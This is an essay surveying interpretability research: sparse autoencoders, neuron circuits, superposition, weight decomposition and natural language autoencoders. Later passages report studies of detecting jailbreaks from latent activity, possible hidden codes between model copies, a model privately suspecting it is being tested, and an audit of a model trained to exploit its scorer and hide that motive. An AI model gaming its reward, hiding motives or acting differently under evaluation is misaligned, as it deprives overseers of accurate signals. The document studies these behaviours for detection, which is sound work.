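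FISTA with the true dictionary was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations at every size, so the activations contained enough information. The researchers also learned a dictionary without an encoder, alternating between finding codes with FISTA and adjusting the directions to fit them. With up to 500 features, this method reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Overall, the autoencoders' codes were no better than the raw activations.

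More data helped the alternating method but not the autoencoders. With 100 features, the average correlation between the alternating method's latents and the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 examples to 1,000. ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU autoencoders got worse.

The researchers had expected the encoder to be the main problem, so they kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation hardly improved, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4, while the alternating method reached 0.75 to 0.95 except at the largest sizes. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output made no difference, and tuning the penalty λ helped only a little.

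This happened because the learned dictionary vectors pointed in the wrong directions, though their lengths were fine. With 5,000 features, their average cosine with the true directions was between 0.2 and 0.35, or 70 to 78 degrees off. FISTA finds the best code for whatever dictionary it receives, but when the directions are wrong, even the best code doesn't identify the right features. The ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 latents when ten features were active, and only about one of those latents was correct.

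*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a similar failure on other artificial data. None of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true direction, and the codes had about ten times too many active latents.

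The diagnosis has an important exception at 100 features, where the TopK autoencoder's directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones. FISTA on that dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations, yet about half the latents that TopK's own encoder activated were wrong. The dictionary was good and the encoder was the weak part, as in the triangle. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say TopK's advantage disappears at larger sizes, although one of their captions reports cosines above 0.9 at every size.

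At 5,000 features and above, the alternating method failed too. Its directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones, and its correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. The researchers conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem. Their experiment probably overstates the difficulty, because the training set had only 5,000 examples. With 5,000 features and ten active at once, each feature appeared about ten times, whereas Bricken and colleagues had around two million activations per latent. The failure with 100 features is better evidence against autoencoders, because it persisted with 100,000 training examples.

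### The same methods on Pythia and Gemma

On real language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare the methods on ordinary classification tasks. They trained classifiers on eight text datasets, using activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, 2,048 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Autoencoder codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
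| Alternating method with FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The alternating method did better than the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets for Gemma, so per-input inference is at least practical with 16,384 latents. Its lead over raw activations is tiny for both models. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, about 24 per latent, so those autoencoders were probably badly undertrained.

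More importantly, these tests use text of the same kind as the training text. The researchers point out that no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural language. The failure on new combinations is well established for artificial data, but no one has measured it directly in a language model.

### Latent counts as a warning

A dictionary that fails on some inputs would still be useful if researchers could tell when it fails. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) proposes two warning signs: an unusually high number of active latents and a large reconstruction error.

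They first trained a small character-level GPT-2 model on children's stories without typos, so that typos would be new to it. They then added typos to the stories. When every word contained one, the number of different latents active across a story rose by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in three-quarters of the words of exam questions raised the count by about 10%, while accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%. Part of the increase in Llama may be due to tokenization, since a misspelled word often splits into more tokens, and more tokens can activate more latents. This doesn't affect the small model, because each of its tokens is a single character.

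Suresh and colleagues also gave Llama 9,938 jailbreak prompts, of which 4,571 succeeded. Successful prompts activated more latents on the last token than unsuccessful ones did. The researchers think the extra latents represent spurious concepts that interfere with refusal.

To combine the two signs, they defined an "energy score":

‖y − ŷ‖² / s + the sum over all latents of zᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

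Here s is the median squared error on the training text, and pᵢ is how often latent i fires there. A latent that fires on one token in ten gets a weight of 2.2, and one that fires on one in a thousand gets 6.9, so latents that rarely fire in training raise the score most.

On the small model, the score separated clean stories from stories with typos in 80% of the words almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. With typos in 20% of the words, the AUC was 0.815. A standard measure of distance from the training activations had AUCs of 0.982 at the 80% typo rate and 0.762 at 20%, so most of this detection is possible without an autoencoder.

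The results for jailbreaks are much weaker. A detector based on latent counts could tell successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones 67.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The study didn't test whether it could tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts, as a monitor would have to. False alarms are another problem. At one of the better thresholds for the 80% typo test, 2.3% of clean stories set off the alarm. At that rate, if one input in a thousand were unfamiliar, there would be about 23 false alarms for each real one.

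Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that successful jailbreaks produced latent strengths closer to the average for unsuccessful ones. This cut the jailbreak success rate on held-out prompts from 46% to 7%. The method doesn't require the latents to have correct labels, and the researchers say it doesn't depend on any single latent being interpretable.

Both signs can miss a wrong code. In the triangle, the encoder that had never seen features 1 and 3 together activates no latents when both have strength 1. The reconstruction error is large, but the latent count goes down instead of up. With all three features active, the code can be wrong even though there is no reconstruction error and the count is normal. In a TopK autoencoder, such as the one in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the number of active latents is fixed, so it can't be used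 to detect a wrong code. Suresh and colleagues used only autoencoders with an L1 penalty for this reason. A high energy score is a good reason to distrust a code, but wrong codes can also have low scores.

A latent that stays inactive on unfamiliar inputs isn't necessarily reliable either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a latent can avoid false positives on unseen inputs while becoming worse at detecting its own concept.

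### What a claim about every combination assumes

More training text can't solve the problem. Suppose again that a model has a million features and a hundred are active on each token. The 40 billion tokens used to train the largest GPT-4 dictionary could include every pair of features, but at most 4% of the possible groups of three, even if no group of three ever repeated. Combinations repeat constantly in real text, so the true coverage would be far lower, and almost none of the possible larger groups would appear.

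A method that learns each feature separately doesn't need training data containing every combination of features. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a condition under which a rule learned on one kind of data will work on another. The rule should depend on few features, and the two kinds of data should overlap enough on the features that matter or that the rule uses, though they can differ in any other way. The triangle encoder fails this condition because latent 1, which should depend on feature 1 alone, computes z₁ − z₃, and the training data never contained features 1 and 3 together. A rule that used only z₁ would have met the condition. However, the theorem assumes the features are already known, and a dictionary is supposed to discover them.

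A claim about every input therefore needs an assumption about the model itself. Peng and colleagues postulate that activations have an exact sparse code in the same fixed directions, and this would have to hold on every text, including texts nobody has written yet. Researchers would also need to have learned those directions correctly and to use an inference method that works for any sparse combination of them.

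The typo results may count against the assumption. If unusual inputs make a model use many more of its own features at once, codes could stop being unique on the inputs that matter most for safety. But the extra latents could also come from the encoder estimating the codes badly. Researchers could check by running FISTA on the same activations with the same dictionary. If FISTA found equally accurate codes with the usual number of latents, the cause would be the encoder. If FISTA also needed more latents, the cause would be the dictionary or the model.

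## Neurons, weights and verbal descriptions as rival units, 2025 to 2026

Nearly every dictionary described so far came from the activations of a single layer. In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that this may be a mistake however good the autoencoder is. Even a dictionary with no error could consist of features of the activations, which are patterns that help describe the numbers. Researchers want features of the model, which are the variables its later layers compute with, and the two may differ.

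### Features that only the next layer reveals

One of their examples is an MLP that uses ten neurons to compute x² from a single number x. Three neurons are enough to show the problem:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x − 2)

output = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the output is 0, 1, 4 and 9. At x = 3, the activation is (3, 2, 1), and 1·3 + 2·2 + 2·1 = 9. The rest of the model uses only this sum, so the only direction that matters is (1, 2, 2). The activations alone don't reveal that direction. As x rises from 0 to 3, they trace a path with two bends, which an autoencoder can describe well with other directions. To find (1, 2, 2), we have to look at the weights applied to the neurons' outputs.

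One commenter pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations recovers the direction. It does, and in the small example the gradient is (1, 2, 2) whenever all three neurons are active. But the gradient contains information about the later computation, which is what Chughtai and Bushnaq wanted researchers to use. Another commenter thought that steering with a latent or removing it is enough to show whether the model uses it. The reply was that a direction merely close to the right one would pass the same test, an objection that also applies to the clamping experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet.

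A third commenter didn't mind if a dictionary had a "red square" latent where the model has separate features for red and square, as long as people could understand the concepts. One of the pair replied that this defense applies equally to the raw coordinates of the activation, which lose no information.

I think the objection holds as a warning about what activations alone can establish, but it doesn't prove that dictionaries fail. Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument. They also doubt that basic transcoders solve the problem. If the data happen to lie on a complicated curve and an MLP simply rotates the plane containing it, a transcoder will learn pieces of the curve even though the model doesn't use the curve.

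### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Neurons avoid some of these difficulties. Together they give an MLP's activation exactly, on every input. They don't depend on an autoencoder's random seed, and the model itself computes with them. What remains doubtful is whether a neuron keeps one meaning, and whether few enough neurons matter at once for anyone to follow them. (The x² example is a warning here too, because none of its neurons computes the square.)

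Researchers at Transluce and Stanford tested the number of neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. The score is

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons kept) / (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons kept)

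If the full model's preference is 4 logits, the circuit's is 3.8 and the baseline is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. A second test removed the circuit and kept everything else, to check that the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough to do nearly perfectly on both tests, so neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of autoencoder latents.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used an MLP's outputs in place of its neurons. A matrix mixes the neurons together to produce these outputs, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap.

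This is good evidence that a dictionary isn't necessary for a small circuit. But the researchers chose each circuit from 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 more from the same template. Setting a neuron to its average also preserves any effect it has in every sentence of the template. The 200 neurons therefore account for the contrast between singular and plural verbs, but the model may need many more to produce the sentence.

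### The early evidence for superposition

The belief that neurons are too mixed to interpret goes back to studies of image classifiers. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence from those studies. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of those neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that could be an example of such storage. If he is right about the circuit, "car" was a feature of the activations in Chughtai and Bushnaq's sense.

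The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. He trained a version with newer design features but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

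By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, principal components of the activations gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than neurons did. Both results could be right, since AlexNet also lacks the newer design features.

### One main job

Language models now commonly use a neuron with two sets of input weights, g and u:

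a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU and is close to zero when its input is strongly negative. The first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines whether the activation a is positive or negative. The neuron adds a fixed vector w, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations have opposite effects. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and interprets each separately.

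He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many also have minor uses related to it. About 7% do two related things, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. By contrast, the median neuron in the one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14 in 2023.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history makes the combination understandable, but the neuron still isn't monosemantic in the sense of responding to one concept. Someone who knew only the label "do it yourself" would not predict that it fires on "iy".

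Cammarata says the 90% figure also changes with the threshold for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, he considered only strong activations and judged about 97% of neurons not to be arbitrary mixtures, which is a looser standard than having one main job.

### Removing the weak activations

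Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether the weak activations matter. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

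They call this effect modest. It is small in nats, but it looks larger when converted to training compute as before. On the illustrative curve used for splice tests, where the original loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats, equivalent to losing about two-thirds of the compute. The real figure for Qwen could be quite different. Still, a model without its weak activations may be noticeably worse than the original, and whether it relies heavily on them for a few unusual inputs can't be seen from the average loss.

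The researchers then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some had several. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes, which would be easy to miss in a small sample of text.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A judge model could use a description to tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but it only had to distinguish these passages from random text, which is easy. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, though this test covered only strong activations.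 The descriptions also helped the agents write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is impressive because it required going beyond the examples they had.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions fit best in those ranges, as with the Arabic latent. Strong activations may be enough to summarize what a model usually does. A claim about every forward pass would also have to explain the other 94% of activations, or give a reason to believe that their combined effect never matters.

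### More neurons in larger models

All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. Later in November 2026, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of dense models, which have no separate experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, for example. But the number of neurons needed kept rising:

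| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For a researcher reading a forward pass, the number of active units matters more than the share, because nobody can go through 286,000 neurons for one token. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged only 235 active latents per token, but it had a large reconstruction error, which neurons avoid.

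The 7.8% figure for the Goodfire model also leaves out the neurons in its shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same loss.

A neuron in an expert can also look selective because the router sends that expert only a narrow range of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, instead of the router, grouped the tokens. This may not apply to the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

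### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts might still have the same effect in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes the token "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* to argue that researchers should interpret what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire.

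They read a neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a technique that Anthropic researchers introduced in Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation, it starts by nudging the residual stream at one layer and recording how the final layer changes. Averaging over many texts gives a matrix J. If U is the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores, the effect of a neuron's output vector w is roughly

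UJw

and the highest scores show which tokens the neuron promotes.

Shone and Dunlap found with this approach that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

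The result weakens the old objection that neurons are meaningless mixtures. It is less helpful for monitoring, because someone who sees the "John" neuron fire can't tell whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. J is an average over ordinary text, so the same vector could have a different effect in an unusual context. A rate of 1% of sampled cases also doesn't rule out a neuron with a rare second use.

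The companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, much as latents had. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

### A compressed residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that a well-trained model working near its capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its neurons. The stream needs compression more because a single vector has to carry the results of all the layers. She argues that if the neurons were compressed too, interference would build up and cause too much noise, and a mechanism to correct the errors would probably use more resources than the compression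 saved.

One of the best-known toy examples of computation in superposition also now looks doubtful. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues built a small network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to noise in the residual stream, which mixed the inputs together in the training labels. Removing this mixing eliminated the advantage.

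If Linsefors is right, researchers who managed to describe what each MLP reads and writes in terms of neurons would still need some way to separate the features that share the residual stream between layers, as the dictionaries for Sonnet and GPT-4 try to do.

### Splitting the weights

Chughtai and Bushnaq suggested decomposing the weights, because the weights contain all of a model's functional structure. The weights are also the same on every forward pass, whereas activations change with every input. If the matrices P₁, P₂ and so on add up to a weight matrix W, then

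P₁x + P₂x + … = Wx

for every input x, including inputs that nobody has tried. No dictionary of activations comes with a guarantee like that.

The hard part is finding pieces that each do one job. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published in 2025, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads the input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u, so its matrix is uvᵀ. Training pushes the sum toward the original weights.
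2. For each input, have small trained networks estimate how important each piece is, as a number g between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a random factor between its g and 1, and run the model. A piece with g = 1 stays whole, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear.
4. Adjust the pieces and the estimates so that the output stays the same whatever the random factors are, with a penalty on the total of the g values.

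The random factors make this a stricter test than removing one piece at a time. If the model had a backup copy of some calculation, removing either copy alone would do no harm, so both might look unimportant. Shrinking many pieces together reveals that the calculation matters.

However, the guarantee covers only the sum, not the choice of pieces. Suppose W passes two numbers through unchanged. It can be split into one piece for each number, or one for each of the diagonal directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Either way, the pieces sum exactly to W. On the input (1, 0), the first split needs only one piece, while the second needs both, which contribute (½, ½) and (½, −½). The penalty favors the first split if the training inputs always have just one non-zero number, and the second if they always lie along the diagonals.

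The choice of pieces depends on the training inputs, much as a dictionary does. The pieces would still sum exactly to W even if an unusual input needed many of them at once, or if the small networks mispredicted which ones it needed. Keeping W as a single piece would also be exact on every input, but it would not explain anything.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested their method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew, including a version of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, so they could compare the pieces with those mechanisms. On a language model, researchers can check that the pieces add up to the weights, but they can check the importance estimates only on the text and random factors they sample.

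VPD, a newer parameter decomposition method, found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons, which Linsefors cites as evidence that neurons aren't in superposition. This is suggestive, since a layer that packed in extra computations should need extra pieces. But the count can be low for other reasons. Singular value decomposition, for example, can rebuild an MLP's input weights from at most one piece per dimension of the residual stream, and MLPs usually have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. VPD could also have merged mechanisms that rarely occur apart in its training text.

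### Activations described in words

Natural language autoencoders drop the fixed list altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model at Anthropic. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation and t the text, the loss is the average of

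‖h − reconstructor(t)‖²

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. Gradients can't pass through the choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error. The researchers first trained both on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the verbalizer produced nonsense. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations scaled to length 1.

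A verbal description can combine familiar ideas in a new way, or name something for which no dictionary has a latent. But verbal descriptions don't give researchers the finite list they would need to make a claim about all of a model's features. Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection applies here too, because the loss rewards only reconstructing activations from one layer.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code that hid information in the word order or punctuation. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

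To test whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses, they edited them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference, Δ, to the activation:

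new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time. But when they replaced the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. (The replacement did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer already known to contain the plan.) Like clamping, the successful edit shows that a direction has an effect, not that the description is complete.

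Some of the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. On average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training even as reconstruction improved, so low reconstruction error isn't evidence that every claim is true, just as it isn't evidence that a sparse code is correct.

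Researchers can check a description's claims about a text by reading the text, but claims about what the model is "thinking" are harder to check. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when its written answer gave no sign of suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe the suspicion directly, so they changed things that should affect it. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to reduce the signs of suspicion in the descriptions, and steering the model toward or away from the idea of a test changed them in the expected direction. These results support the general trend but not any single description, because the verbalizer is itself a language model and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

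The method did help in an audit of a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions, and less than 3% with other tools, including a sparse autoencoder. The choice of layer mattered, since descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

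Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Researchers instead read a sample of descriptions and treat it as a source of hypotheses. They also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor, even though other methods can detect it.

Anthropic's priorities have moved toward this kind of use. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term goal of fully understanding models by decomposing them into parts. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behavior to its causes.
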